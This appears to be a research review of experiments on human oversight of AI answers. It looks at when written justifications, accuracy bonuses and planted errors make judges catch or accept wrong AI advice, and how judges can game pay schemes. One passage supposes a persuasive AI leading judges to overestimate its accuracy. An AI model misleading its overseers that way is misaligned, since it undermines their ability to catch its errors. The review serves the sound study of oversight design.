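In psychology, accountability means expecting that you may have to justify a judgement to someone else. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed research on when this expectation reduces people's biases, leaves them unchanged or makes them worse. People who expect to answer for their accuracy often process information more carefully and revise their beliefs more sensibly. But judges can also satisfy an audience by telling it what it wants to hear.

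*Do the Right Thing*, a study of managers, found that accountability sometimes led them to emphasise information acceptable to the people they answered to over the most accurate information. In an advertising agency, for example, the research department may expect decisions to rest on figures, while the creative department may prefer empathy and personal judgement. Having to justify a decision can make each group rely even more on its usual approach.

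A judge in an oversight study may guess what the researchers want. If the instructions suggest that the AI is usually right, the judge can easily defend accepting its answer even when it is wrong. Asking for written reasons is more likely to improve the verdict if the judge doesn't know which answer the person reading them prefers.

It probably also matters when judges learn that they must explain their verdicts. A judge who knows from the start has a reason to look for weaknesses before deciding, while one who finds out afterwards has already chosen and may just search for evidence that fits. Even with advance notice, a judge can decide on instinct and write the justification later, and readers may not be able to tell. A researcher could ask judges for the best evidence on each side before they give a verdict, though this takes longer.

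Researchers distinguish between outcome accountability, where people answer for their results, and process accountability, where they answer for how they reached a decision. An accuracy bonus is outcome accountability, and paying for good reasons is closer to process accountability. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* reviews experimental research that emphasises the benefits of judging people on their process, and points out blind spots in that research. If a study grades rationales, judges may learn to describe a careful process without following it.

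### Written reasons against a cash prize

The bond-rating experiment described earlier, from Ashton's (1990) *Pressure and Performance in Accounting Decision Settings*, tested written justification as well as a cash prize for accuracy. According to Camerer and Hogarth's summary, when people worked only from the companies' figures, having to justify their ratings in writing raised the average number correct from 4.64 to 5.31. Feedback raised it to 5.55, and the prize raised it to 5.58. Written justification therefore produced about 70% of the improvement that the prize did.

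The prize had the opposite effect on people who also had a score to guide them. Camerer and Hogarth don't say what written justification did in that case, but the study's subtitle calls the effects of incentives, feedback and justification "paradoxical".

A later experiment, reported in *The effect of justification type on agreement with a decision aid* (Jones, Brown and Wheeler, 2001), tested justification with and without a decision aid of the kind that auditors use. People who had to justify every decision performed better than those who justified none, but only when they had no aid. With the aid, the requirement improved neither their performance nor their agreement with its advice.

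This is discouraging for oversight, because a judge who is checking an AI's answer already has its advice. Still, a debate differs from a decision aid because it gives the judge arguments to examine, not just a recommendation. The harm from money also may not carry over to newer tasks. Ashton's prize seemed to draw people away from the aid, but in a price-estimation task with almost 1,500 people, Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues found that financial incentives made people rely on an algorithm more than fixed pay did (*Incentives, Framing, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, 2026, earlier titled *Incentives, Framing, and Trust in AI*). Relying more on an algorithm helps only when its advice is good, and the experiment varied pay for performance, not pay for reasons.

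### When only one verdict needs a reason

Jones and colleagues also tried requiring a justification only from people who disagreed with the decision aid. This made people agree with the aid more in every condition. The researchers found partial support for the idea that it also improved performance compared with making people justify every decision. They recommend it to organisations that want a decision aid to have more influence. The same rule could be harmful in AI oversight, where researchers usually want judges to resist an AI when it is wrong.

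Even a little required writing can change a judge's verdict. Suppose a judge gets a fixed fee plus 50 cents for a correct verdict, and must write for 30 seconds to reject the AI's answer but not to accept it. At $18 an hour, that time is worth 15 cents. If the judge thinks the answer is wrong with probability *q*, rejecting it is worth 50*q* − 15 cents on average, and accepting it is worth 50(1 − *q*) cents. Rejecting is better only when *q* is above 65%, so a judge who is 60% sure the answer is wrong would do better to accept it.

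A two-minute explanation would cost the judge 60 cents of time, more than the whole bonus, so a judge who cared only about money would never reject an answer. Beck and colleagues observed a related problem when people had to correct the AI mistakes they flagged.

Requiring judges to explain both acceptances and rejections is simpler than paying them 15 cents for each rejection to cover the writing. With that payment, a judge who could write the explanation in ten seconds would earn more by rejecting any answer that seemed more than 40% likely to be wrong, including some that were probably right.

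One verdict may be harder to justify than the other. In the web-page experiments, workers could show that a page was relevant by quoting a single passage, but no one passage could show that the whole page was irrelevant. Some workers wrote "N/A" as their reason for rejecting a page. Kutlu and colleagues considered requiring quotations only for relevant pages, but decided against it because workers might then choose "not relevant" to save effort. A judge checking an AI's answer can face the reverse problem, since one contradiction may be enough to reject a long answer, while accepting it properly means checking every claim. Judges could be allowed to list what they checked instead of quoting one decisive passage.

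### Reasons that a chatbot can write

McDonnell and colleagues' explanation for why rationales help assumes that faking one takes about as much work as doing the task honestly. Language models make that much less likely, because a worker can pick an answer at random and ask a chatbot for a passage that supports it. Software can check that the quotation appears on the page, but that won't catch a chatbot that copies a genuine passage. Free-form reasons are even easier to generate.

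The crowdsourcing experiments on rationales took place before such chatbots were widely available, so the same requirement might help less now. Paying for polished writing could reward workers for using a chatbot, because its explanation may look better than an honest judge's hurried notes. Workers may also ask the chatbot for the verdict itself, and the study then measures how well one AI can judge another.

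Judges can be rewarded for good explanations with more work instead of a bonus. In the debates run by Khan and colleagues, judges who explained themselves well were more likely to be kept on. But the experiment had no comparison group without this incentive, so it can't show whether the incentive improved the verdicts or only the explanations.

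## Does an accuracy bonus stop judges from accepting wrong AI advice?

Accuracy bonuses have rarely stopped people from accepting wrong AI answers. A larger bonus helped in an experiment with mazes, where anyone who followed the AI's route could see its mistake. Bonuses made little or no difference when people checked facts or figures from company reports. In an experiment with hotel reviews, people who would lose ten cents per mistake accepted bad advice slightly more often than people on flat pay.

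### Accepting an answer to save effort

A judge who accepts an AI's answer avoids the work of finding one. *When Thinking Pays Off* models this as a choice between accepting the answer and solving the problem alone. The judge earns γ for a right answer and pays a fine of β for a wrong one. If the judge solves the problem alone, the model also subtracts λ, the value the judge places on the time and effort. P_AI is the probability that the AI is right, and P_H is the probability that the judge would be right alone.

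Accepting earns P_AI γ − (1 − P_AI)β on average, and solving earns P_H γ − (1 − P_H)β − λ. A judge who wants the better of the two accepts when

P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β).

If the judge didn't mind effort, they would accept advice only from an AI at least as accurate as they are. The last term lowers that standard, so the judge also accepts advice from some less accurate AIs.

Suppose a judge working alone would be right 80% of the time and values the effort at one cent. The table shows how reliable the AI must be for the judge to accept its answer.

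| Reward for a right answer | Fine for a wrong answer | Judge accepts if the AI is right at least |
|---|---|---|
| 6 cents | None | 63% of the time |
| 6 cents | 6 cents | 72% of the time |
| 50 cents | None | 78% of the time |
| $5 | None | 79.8% of the time |

Raising the reward from 6 to 50 cents makes this judge stop accepting answers from an AI that is right 70% of the time. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, accepting is the better choice at any reward, so the judge will keep accepting the one answer in ten that is wrong.

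In this model, judges overrely when they defer to an AI that is less accurate than they are. Most experiments instead count every accepted wrong answer as overreliance, even when the judge was sensible to trust the AI. A large enough bonus can almost stop judges from deferring to a less accurate AI, but they may still accept many wrong answers from a good one.

The model also assumes that the judge knows how reliable the AI is. In the paper, the AI attaches a confidence score to each answer, and the scores match its actual accuracy. But a persuasive AI can lead a judge to think it is right 90% of the time when it is right only half the time. The judge will then accept its answers whether the reward is six cents or $500, because accepting seems both easier and more accurate.

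Most judges care about more than money. On flat pay, γ and β are both zero, and a judge who cared only about money would accept every answer to save effort. Many people on flat pay try harder than that. If being right is worth 20 cents to the judge in personal satisfaction, the thresholds become 76% with a six-cent bonus and 79% with a 50-cent one, so the larger bonus hardly changes which answers the judge accepts.

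*When Thinking Pays Off* proposes paying judges extra for correct answers they reach independently. This directly compensates them for their effort but creates new problems.

### A larger bonus for solving mazes

Judges can also check the AI's reasoning, which may take much less effort than solving the problem themselves. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke et al., 2023) tested how the effort of checking and the reward for accuracy affect overreliance. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, and an AI suggested one. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

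In the experiment on pay, 114 people worked on large, 50-by-50 mazes. Half of them saw the AI's route, and the others saw only its suggested exit. Everyone earned one cent per correct answer in one half of the task and 50 cents in the other half, in random order. They had first practised with the AI and got feedback on their answers, but they got none during the main task.

The AI was wrong on about a quarter of the mazes, so a thorough check would raise a participant's chance of being right from about 75% to nearly 100%. That increase is worth about 12 cents per maze at the higher bonus rate and a quarter of a cent at the lower one. At the base pay of $4 for 20 minutes, 12 cents would cover a little over half a minute of checking, and a quarter of a cent would cover less than a second.

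People accepted fewer wrong AI answers when offered the higher bonus of 50 cents, but highlighting the route, which let them see the mistake, had a larger effect. On the scale of the researchers' statistical model, the higher bonus reduced overreliance by 0.93 (95% credible interval 0.41 to 1.46), and the highlighted route reduced it by 2.47.

This experiment had no flat-pay group, so it is less clear that 50 cents would have worked better than flat pay. Everyone experienced both rates, and someone who has just earned 50 cents a maze may lose interest when the reward drops to a cent. Vasconcelos and colleagues chose this design because people judge rewards against a reference point, as Yin and colleagues found with their picture puzzles. Some of the difference between the two rates could come from people trying less hard for a cent. Gneezy and Rustichini's results suggest that such a small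 reward may be worse than none.

Other experiments in the series used flat pay and varied how easy it was to check the AI:

- The highlighted route reduced overreliance in the large mazes, but not in the small or medium ones.
- Written directions ("left, up, right" and so on) were no better than no explanation at all.
- When the part of the route beyond the wall appeared in blue, overreliance fell to zero, although only 15 people saw this version.

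Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people are unlikely to agree with an AI when they know it is wrong. Judges in oversight studies rarely get an obvious sign that the AI is wrong. A written argument is more like the written directions in the Vasconcelos study, because the judge has to compare each step with the evidence to find the mistake.

### Double pay for fact-checkers

Jain and colleagues tested a bonus in a more realistic task. Their raters decided whether sentences written by Google's Gemini chatbot were accurate, and could research them online. Some raters also had help from an AI fact-checker that searched the web, quoted evidence, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict.

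The bonus results cover 280 sentences for which the AI fact-checker's confidence was 62% or lower. Its verdict was right on only 60.5% of them. People working alone did better than the AI on these sentences, so human checking could be most useful here.

The researchers offered the bonus in three versions of the task. One group of raters had no AI help. Another saw the AI's search results and selected quotations, and a third saw its reasoning and verdict as well. In each version, raters who completed at least six ratings and got at least 80% of them right would receive an extra hour's pay. Separate groups of raters did the same three versions without a bonus.

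| AI help | Accuracy without a bonus | Accuracy with a bonus | Chance of a difference this large if the bonus had no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 68.9% | 30% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 72.4% | 75% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | Slightly lower | 54% |

The bonus had no clear effect in any version, but the results do not rule out a moderate effect on people working alone. The reported standard errors give a 95% confidence interval for the change in their accuracy of about −3 to +8 percentage points. For raters with AI help, a gain of more than about 5 points is unlikely.

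Unassisted raters did improve on the sentences that the AI got wrong, from 61.4% without the bonus to 67.1% with it. These raters never saw the AI's advice, so their improvement doesn't show that money helps people resist wrong advice. Jain and colleagues think these sentences were harder, so the bonus may have encouraged people to research difficult claims more thoroughly. Even for this, the evidence is weak, because a difference that large would arise by chance 4.9% of the time and the researchers made several other comparisons. The overall figures also imply that accuracy on the remaining sentences fell slightly, from 71% to about 70%.

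The raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict are the real test of overreliance. Without a bonus, they were right on 86% of the sentences the AI got right, compared with 71% for people working alone. But their overall accuracy implies that they were right on only about 45% of the sentences the AI got wrong, compared with 61% for people working alone. Seeing the AI's answer led many of them to give wrong ratings they would otherwise have avoided.

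Among raters who could earn the bonus, those with the full assistant were still much less accurate than unassisted raters on cases the AI got wrong (p < 0.001). The estimated gap was larger than it had been without the bonus, partly because the unassisted raters had improved.

Removing the AI's reasoning and verdict worked better. Raters who saw only search results and quotations did no worse than people working alone on cases the AI got wrong, with or without a bonus. These raters had to reach their own conclusions, and some of the evidence was probably useful even when the AI had drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

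Jain and colleagues suggest that AI help may be less useful to motivated raters, but the difference they found could easily be due to chance. The search results and quotations improved accuracy by 6.0 percentage points without a bonus (statistically significant) and by 3.5 points with one (not significant).

### Did the fact-checkers have a good enough reason to try?

The extra hour's pay was generous, but many raters had little chance of earning it. Raters in the main experiments completed about 14 ratings an hour. Someone with 70% accuracy has a 16% chance of getting at least 80% of 14 ratings right, compared with 45% for someone with 80% accuracy. Improving from 70% to 80% was therefore worth about 29% of an hour's pay. That was a strong incentive for raters who thought they could improve that much, but those who doubted it may have ignored the bonus.

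The rule also gave raters a reason to slow down and do fewer ratings, since someone with 70% accuracy is more likely to reach the 80% standard by luck over six ratings than over 14. Raters who could earn the bonus took longer per sentence, by roughly the same amount in each version of the task. They may have been more careful, or some may have realised that fewer ratings would improve their chances of earning the bonus.

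Raters who could not earn a bonus had other reasons to be careful. All raters were told why checking AI output matters and that quality was more important than quantity, and they passed a short comprehension quiz. Raters with AI help also saw warnings that the assistant could be wrong. The experiment therefore tested whether a bonus adds anything to this encouragement. A bonus might have had more effect on careless judges.

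Timing also weakens the comparison. The unassisted bonus group worked at the same time as the groups without a bonus, but the assisted bonus groups worked a week later. Raters from the same pool became more accurate during the project, scoring 74.1% on these sentences in a later unassisted test, up from 67.3%. If they had already improved during that week, the bonus would have looked more effective than it was, but the assisted groups still showed no improvement.

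### A prize that few people could win

Beck and colleagues found no effect of a bonus in a much larger experiment. They showed 2,784 people tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, and asked whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written these AI suggestions themselves to control where the mistakes appeared.

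The researchers paid every participant £1.95 for ten tables and told half of them that the most accurate 10% would get another 75 pence. They measured performance on the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure. The bonus had no significant effect on accuracy, the number of wrong figures people accepted or the number of correct figures they rejected.

For someone with an average chance of winning, the prize was worth 7.5 pence, or about 4% of the fixed pay. Beck and colleagues suggest the prize may have been too small or have seemed out of reach. They also suggest participants were already doing their best. Some wrote to say they enjoyed the work, and people often spent longer on each table than the researchers had expected.

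Some of the mistakes were also too difficult for participants to spot. They caught 82% of misspelt or invented figures and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of mistakes that required them to understand the rules for reporting emissions. A bonus could encourage people to recheck the column heading, but they couldn't learn those rules in a few minutes.

Participants' attitudes towards AI mattered more than the prize. Some had answered questions about AI and automation a week earlier, in a seemingly unrelated survey. Those with more favourable views accepted more wrong figures and were less accurate overall. This fits the effort model, since people who already think an AI is reliable have less reason to check it, however much they can earn by being right.

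The experiment also tested what happens when rejecting an answer takes more work. Half of the participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they said the AI's figure was wrong. This made them miss more of the AI's mistakes but also reject fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68%, against 66% for the others), but the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for participants' characteristics and the time they spent.

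Beck and colleagues recommend having one group look for mistakes and another correct them, so that no one can save effort by accepting an answer.

### When a bonus makes people listen to the AI more

When judges have already given their own answer, keeping it takes less effort than switching to the AI's. A bonus might then encourage them to take the AI's advice more seriously, whether it is right or wrong.

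Haduong and Smith (2024), in *Raising the Stakes*, asked people to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or written to deceive. Participants judged each of 16 reviews alone, saw an AI's verdict and could then change their answer. The researchers had chosen reviews so that the AI was wrong on about half of them. Of the 85 people in the analysis, 40 were on flat pay and 45 could earn a bonus for accuracy. For half of the reviews, the bonus started at $2 and fell by 80 cents with each mistake. For the others, it started at $1 and fell by 10 cents.

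| | 80 cents per mistake, compared with flat pay | 10 cents per mistake, compared with flat pay |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a wrong answer after good advice | More often (p = 0.008) | No significant difference (p = 0.530) |
| Keeping a right answer despite bad advice | No significant difference (p = 0.995) | Less often (p = 0.013) |

Overall, people who could earn a bonus changed their answers in 16.3% of cases, compared with 11.6% for people on flat pay. At high stakes, they made better use of good advice without becoming more vulnerable to bad advice. At low stakes, they became slightly worse at resisting bad advice.

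Haduong and Smith emphasise that people resisted bad advice better when the stakes were high than when they were low. But people did no better with high stakes than with flat pay, so the difference seems to arise because they were less careful with the low-stakes reviews. Everyone in the bonus group judged both high- and low-stakes reviews, and they may have saved their effort for the ones where mistakes cost more.

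All of these effects were very small, and none improved the final answers. Accuracy was 48% on flat pay and 49% with the bonus, no better than chance. Several participants said they had guessed because they couldn't tell what made a review look fake.

The "high stakes" were also lower than they seem. A participant lost the whole $2 after three mistakes in eight reviews, and someone guessing at random would lose it about 86% of the time. Raising accuracy from 50% to 60% would increase a participant's expected bonus by about 14 cents over the eight high-stakes reviews and 8 cents over the eight low-stakes ones. Participants who were close to guessing therefore had little more reason to try at high stakes than at low stakes.

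In a second experiment with 76 people, the AI also highlighted the words that had influenced its verdict. The bonus no longer made people significantly better at using good advice. At low stakes, people offered the bonus again resisted bad advice less often than people on flat pay (p = 0.009). The highlights didn't help much in checking the AI, since they sometimes marked uninformative words such as "is".

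The price-estimation experiment by Greiner and colleagues had a similar design. Participants estimated the nightly price of holiday apartments in Vienna, and about two thirds of them then saw an algorithm's estimate and could revise their own. Performance pay made people rely more on the algorithm, and they also spent longer on the task than people on fixed pay. Tournament pay also increased both reliance and effort.

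People on fixed pay moved part of the way from their own estimate to the algorithm's, and those on performance pay moved further. The extra movement was about 14% of the distance between the two estimates on the first apartment and about 9% on later ones. Following the algorithm more closely was sensible because it was much better at this task than the participants.

An early summary by Greiner and colleagues reported that incentives also improved performance, but later analysis found no reliable improvement in the final estimates. People's first guesses varied so much that a modest change in how they used the advice was hard to detect in the results.

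Describing the algorithm as including human expertise also made people rely on it more, especially when they received fixed pay. People who were paid for accuracy may have focused less on the description and more on the estimates. They were also already relying on the algorithm more, which left less room for the description to increase their reliance.

These results are a reason for caution in oversight studies that ask judges for an answer before and after they see the AI's arguments, because a bonus may make judges more willing to change their minds. That helps when the AI is right, but a judge who cannot tell good arguments from bad ones may also give up more correct answers.

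### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in several ways that could explain why only one of them clearly found less overreliance with higher pay.

| Experiment | Extra pay for accuracy | Compared with | Could careful checking expose a wrong answer? | Effect on accepting wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vasconcelos and colleagues | 50 cents per correct maze | 1 cent per correct maze | Yes, by tracing the route | Accepted less often |
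| Jain and colleagues | An extra hour's pay for 80% accuracy | Hourly pay | Sometimes, by searching the web | No clear reduction |
| Beck and colleagues | 75 pence for the top 10% | Fixed pay | Usually, except for mistakes about reporting rules | No significant effect |
| Haduong and Smith, high stakes | Up to $2, less 80 cents per mistake | Flat pay | Rarely | No significant effect |
| Haduong and Smith, low stakes | Up to $1, less 10 cents per mistake | Flat pay | Rarely | Accepted slightly more often |
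| Greiner and colleagues | Pay based on performance | Fixed pay | The advice was usually good | Relied on the algorithm more overall |

The size of the bonus explains some of the differences. The prize in Beck's experiment was worth very little to most people, and the high-stakes bonus in Haduong and Smith's experiment gave people who were guessing only a small reason to improve. But size can't easily explain why the bonus worked in the mazes and not in the fact-checking. Getting every high-paid maze right would have earned about $4, the same as the base pay for the whole session, and the fact-checkers could also double their pay.

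However, each correct answer in the mazes earned 50 cents, so people gained from every mistake they caught, while the fact-checkers gained nothing unless they reached 80%. A bonus for each correct rating might have had more effect on fact-checkers who thought 80% was out of reach.

How easily people could check the AI is probably a better explanation. In the mazes, anyone willing to trace the route could tell whether the AI was right. The fact-checkers had to decide whether the evidence supported a claim, and a wrong AI verdict could come with genuine quotations and plausible reasoning. More time helps only if the judge can find the flaw, which is also why the large bonus in Nairobi helped with the bat-and-ball question but not the cancer question.

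Researchers could test whether a bonus's effect depends on how obvious the mistakes are by offering the same bonus for problems with obvious mistakes and problems with hidden ones. Beck and colleagues included both kinds in their tables, but they reported how often people caught each kind only for all participants together. We therefore can't tell from those results whether the bonus helped people catch figures from the wrong column but not mistakes about reporting rules. The experiment was also not a strong test of this, because each person had only four wrong figures to catch and the prize was so small.

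Difficulty can make a bonus more or less useful. A bonus can help more when checking is tedious enough that people are tempted to skip it. In the mazes without highlighted routes, people accepted more wrong answers on medium mazes than on small ones because checking took more work. But a bonus can't help much if extra effort doesn't improve accuracy, and the hotel reviews may have been so hard that even careful people were guessing.

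A bonus may also fail because judges don't realise that they need to check. The fact-checkers in the bonus experiment saw the AI's verdict but not its confidence score, so they didn't know that it was right only about 60% of the time on these sentences. Telling them might not have been enough. In a version of the task without a bonus, raters saw the AI's reasoning, verdict and fairly accurate confidence scores, but still did significantly worse on the AI's mistakes than people working alone.

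Under the effort model, we would expect a bonus to work better alongside a confidence score, because judges would have a reason to check and a way to know when. Jain and colleagues didn't test this combination. Even with an accurate score, judges would still need to be able to check the AI's answers, because the score doesn't identify which of the 60%-confident answers are wrong.

Some of the experiments may have been too small to detect a useful effect. Haduong and Smith had 85 people in their main analysis. In Jain's main set of experiments, the groups without a bonus averaged 72 raters, and each rater saw only some of the sentences. Vasconcelos and colleagues had only 114 people in total, but they could compare each person's behaviour at both rates, which removes much of the variation between people.

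Sample size is a less convincing explanation for Beck's result. The same 2,784 people were enough to detect a two-point difference in accuracy between participants who had to enter corrections and those who didn't. If the prize had improved accuracy by much more than that, the difference would probably have shown up too. A larger bonus, paid for each correct answer, might still have made participants catch more of the mistakes they were able to recognise.

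## Can judges be paid to check the AI without gaming the bonus?

A bonus for each correct verdict pays a judge almost as much for trusting a good AI as for checking it. If the AI is right 90% of the time, a judge who accepts every answer scores 90%. Suppose another judge catches half of the AI's errors but also rejects 5% of its correct answers. Out of 100 answers, this judge gains 5 correct verdicts by catching errors and loses 4.5 by rejecting correct answers, for a score of 90.5%. At 50 cents per correct verdict, checking 100 answers earns this judge only 25 cents more than accepting them all.

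Checking helps a judge's score even less when the AI is more accurate. With an AI that is right 99% of the time, the same judge would score 94.55%, below the 99% for accepting every answer. To beat that 99%, a judge would have to be more than 99 times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one.

### Answering what you know and accepting the rest

Judges can also do better than plain acceptance without checking anything, by using the strategy that Recchia and colleagues suspected in Bowman's experiment. On the exam questions, participants sent the assistant an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they didn't, and they were most accurate when they sent none. The pattern also appeared in a replication with a stronger model. This evidence is only suggestive, because harder questions may lead to longer conversations.

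By a rough calculation, deference could account for the whole benefit. People working alone scored 57.2% on questions with four options, as if they knew 43% of the answers and guessed the rest. If they had copied the assistant on the other 57%, and it was right on 65.6% of those, they would have scored about 80%. They actually scored 75.4% with the assistant. The assistant was probably less accurate on questions that people found hard, so 80% is probably too high. An accuracy bonus would fully reward this strategy, even though the judge never examines the AI's reasoning.

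Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions on law, medicine and the invented language Lojban, where few judges would know the answers. In the first, 192 people each answered four questions after consulting a chatbot, and they did worse than the chatbot itself. They correctly answered 72 of the 192 questions that the chatbot got wrong but, going by their overall score, failed to correctly answer about 100 of the 576 that it got right.

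A bonus for each caught error would have paid judges for all 72 of those successes, but they found contradictions or pieced together the answer in only 40. In another 20, the chatbot switched to the right answer during the conversation. In the remaining 12, the judge clicked the wrong button, already knew the answer, broke the rules by looking it up, or learned nothing useful.

The second experiment gave 106 freelancers more time and money. They each answered 48 questions. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer and then had about 20 minutes to research online. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. Half of the freelancers also received AI-written suggestions about what to look up. Judges with the suggestions were right 73% of the time and those without them 74%, so neither group did better than if they had accepted every GPT-4 answer. Ten people who worked without any AI help scored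 73%.

The first 67 freelancers earned $17.50 per question whatever they answered. The other 39 could earn another $15 for each correct answer. Judges without the suggestions were 74% accurate under both pay schemes. Judges with them were 72% accurate without the bonus and 75% accurate with it. The comparison is weak because the researchers did not assign the bonus at random and also changed the instructions. A judge could have earned an average of $11.25 of the $15 bonus per question simply by copying GPT-4.

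### A bonus for solving the problem alone

Holstein and colleagues tried paying for independent work in *When Thinking Pays Off*. Judges who chose to solve a problem themselves and got it right earned a bonus, θ, on top of the usual reward. In the effort model from the previous section, the judge then accepts the AI's answer when

P_AI ≥ P_H + (θP_H − λ)/(γ + β).

Solving the problem earns an extra θP_H on average and takes effort worth λ to the judge. The bonus exactly offsets the effort when θ = λ/P_H, and the judge then accepts the AI's answer only if the AI is at least as accurate as they are. For a judge who is right 80% of the time and values the effort at one cent, this bonus is 1.25 cents. A larger bonus can lead the judge to solve the problem even when the AI is more accurate. If a right answer earns three cents and the bonus is another three, this judge gains 3.8 cents on average,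 net of effort, by solving the problem and only 3 by accepting the answer of a perfect AI.

In a test of the idea, 180 people had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photos. Each photo came with an AI's label and confidence. Participants could accept the label or press "solve", which hid it and opened a list of 16 categories. One group earned the same for any correct answer, a second could earn the bonus on every photo, and a third could earn it only when the AI's confidence was below 50%. Everyone received £1 and could earn up to £1.80 more.

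| | No bonus | Bonus on every photo | Bonus only at low AI confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for accepting a correct label | 6p | 3p | 3p |
| Pay for solving correctly | 6p | 6p | 9p at low confidence, otherwise 3p |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| AI labels accepted | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Pressed "solve" but gave the AI's label | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Photos completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

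The targeted bonus did influence where people put their effort. They accepted 10.1% of the AI's labels when they could earn the bonus and 45.2% when they couldn't. It also slowed them down and increased their reported mental effort. Multiplying accuracy by the number of photos completed gives about 15.4 correct answers per person, compared with 16.3 for the group without a bonus.

The bonus on every photo was probably too generous. The researchers set it so that solving every photo would pay about as much as accepting every label, assuming that someone who solved everything would finish only 15 photos. But people offered this bonus finished nearly 27 and solved most of them. Someone who solved 27 and got half right would earn 81 pence, while someone who accepted all 30 labels would earn 45 pence.

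### Copying the AI to collect the bonus

A judge who agreed with the AI could accept its label and earn 3 pence, or press "solve", choose the same label and earn 6. Some participants said they took the second option. One explained that they would solve a photo themselves for the bonus even if the AI was right.

But the 45.4% figure does not measure how many people cheated, because it includes every "solve" answer that matched the AI, even from people who had identified the photo honestly. The AI was right on half of the photos, so someone who solved every photo correctly would have matched it half the time.

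Fewer acceptances don't necessarily mean people relied less on the AI. On photos where the AI usually did better than people, the bonus on every photo reduced acceptance from 73.4% to 29.7%, yet accuracy rose from 81.4% to 84.1%. Many people were probably still using the AI's label without pressing "accept". Researchers who measured overreliance only by counting acceptances would mistake this for independent judgement.

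### Do the accuracy differences hold up?

The reported differences in accuracy are much less certain than the paper's statistics suggest. The targeted bonus raised accuracy by one percentage point, with an effect size of *d* = 0.09, meaning that the difference was 9% of the standard deviation. For two groups of 60 people, the test statistic should be about

*t* = *d* × √(60/2) ≈ 0.5.

A difference at least this large would appear by chance about 60% of the time. The paper reports *t* = 5.04 and *p* < 0.001.

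The weights seem to explain the discrepancy. The researchers gave each person a weight of *n*/[*p*(1 − *p*)], where *n* is the number of photos completed and *p* is the person's accuracy. Someone who completed 25 photos with 64% accuracy has a weight of about 109, and 60 such people have a total weight of about 6,500. Using 6,500 instead of 60 in the formula gives a *t* of about 5. The analysis apparently treated the total weight as the number of people in each group.

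The lower accuracy with the bonus on every photo has the same problem. So does the most encouraging result, which was for photos where people usually did better than the AI. Accuracy on these was 49.9% without the targeted bonus and 57.3% with it, but with 60 people per group, that difference gives a *t* of only about 1.4. The experiment therefore doesn't show that either bonus changed accuracy. Reliably detecting an effect as small as the overall one would take about 2,000 people per group.

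The drop in acceptance is still clear after this correction, with *t* values of roughly 7 and 9 instead of the reported 97 and 133. But the weights also distort the averages. For acceptance, *p* is the share of labels a person accepted, so someone who accepted one label out of 30 has almost eight times the weight of someone who accepted 15. The researchers capped the most extreme weights, but the distortion remained. With the bonus on every photo, the reported average of 13.0% is lower than the acceptance rate for any of the three types of photo (15.4%, 17.7% and 29.7%). Averaging the three types equally gives 21%, compared with 33% for the targeted bonus and 48% without a bonus.

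### Paying for one part of a job

Economists have a general explanation for why such bonuses go wrong. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom consider a worker who divides their effort among several tasks. In a simple version with two tasks, how burdensome the work is depends only on total effort, and the employer pays a set rate for each unit of measured output on each task. The worker puts all their effort into the task with the higher rate, and is willing to do both only if the rates are equal.

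If the employer can't measure the second task, α₂ is zero, and any bonus for the first draws effort away from the second. A flat wage can then work better than a bonus if people are willing to do some work without extra pay.

In the photo experiment, the bonus paid people for pressing "solve" and giving the right answer, which researchers could measure. People could do both without thinking independently, which researchers could not measure. When researchers know the correct answers, they can also measure how well judges reject wrong answers and accept right ones. Paying too much for either encourages judges to neglect the other.

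### Paying more when the AI is wrong

One remedy is to pay more for catching an error than for accepting a correct answer. The table shows what three judges would earn from 100 answers under this scheme and some alternatives. The AI is wrong on 10% of ordinary answers, and each question has two possible answers. The careful judge catches half of the errors and rejects 5% of the correct answers.

| Payment rule | Accepts everything | Rejects everything | Careful judge |
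|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cents per correct verdict | $45.00 | $5.00 | $45.25 |
| 50 cents per correct acceptance, $4.50 per caught error | $45.00 | $45.00 | $65.25 |
| $2 per planted error caught, with 20 planted | $0 | $40.00 | $20.00 |
| $2 per correct verdict on 40 gold questions, half of them planted errors | $40.00 | $40.00 | $58.00 |

Paying $4.50 for each caught error raises the gain from careful checking, compared with accepting everything, from 25 cents to $20.25. But it also encourages false alarms. If the judge thinks an answer has probability *q* of being wrong, rejecting it earns 450*q* cents on average and accepting it earns 50(1 − *q*) cents, so rejecting pays more whenever *q* is above 10%. A judge who is 80% sure that an answer is right would therefore earn more on average by rejecting it.

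A smaller bonus causes fewer false alarms, but it also makes it more tempting to accept answers without checking them. With a $1 bonus for each caught error, a judge should reject answers that seem more than a third likely to be wrong. A careful judge then earns $47.75, compared with $45 for someone who accepts everything. False alarms are less of a problem if rejected answers go to a second judge, since they then take up only that judge's time.

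### Planting errors

Researchers can also add wrong answers to the work and pay judges for catching them, so that the incentive to check doesn't depend on how often the AI is wrong. Otherwise, checking becomes more expensive to encourage as the AI improves, which Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call the human-AI contracting paradox. According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, an organisation might even rationally prefer a less reliable AI because it keeps people alert. Collins's *Human-AI collaboration* describes an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a better AI spent less time on each résumé and followed its recommendations blindly.

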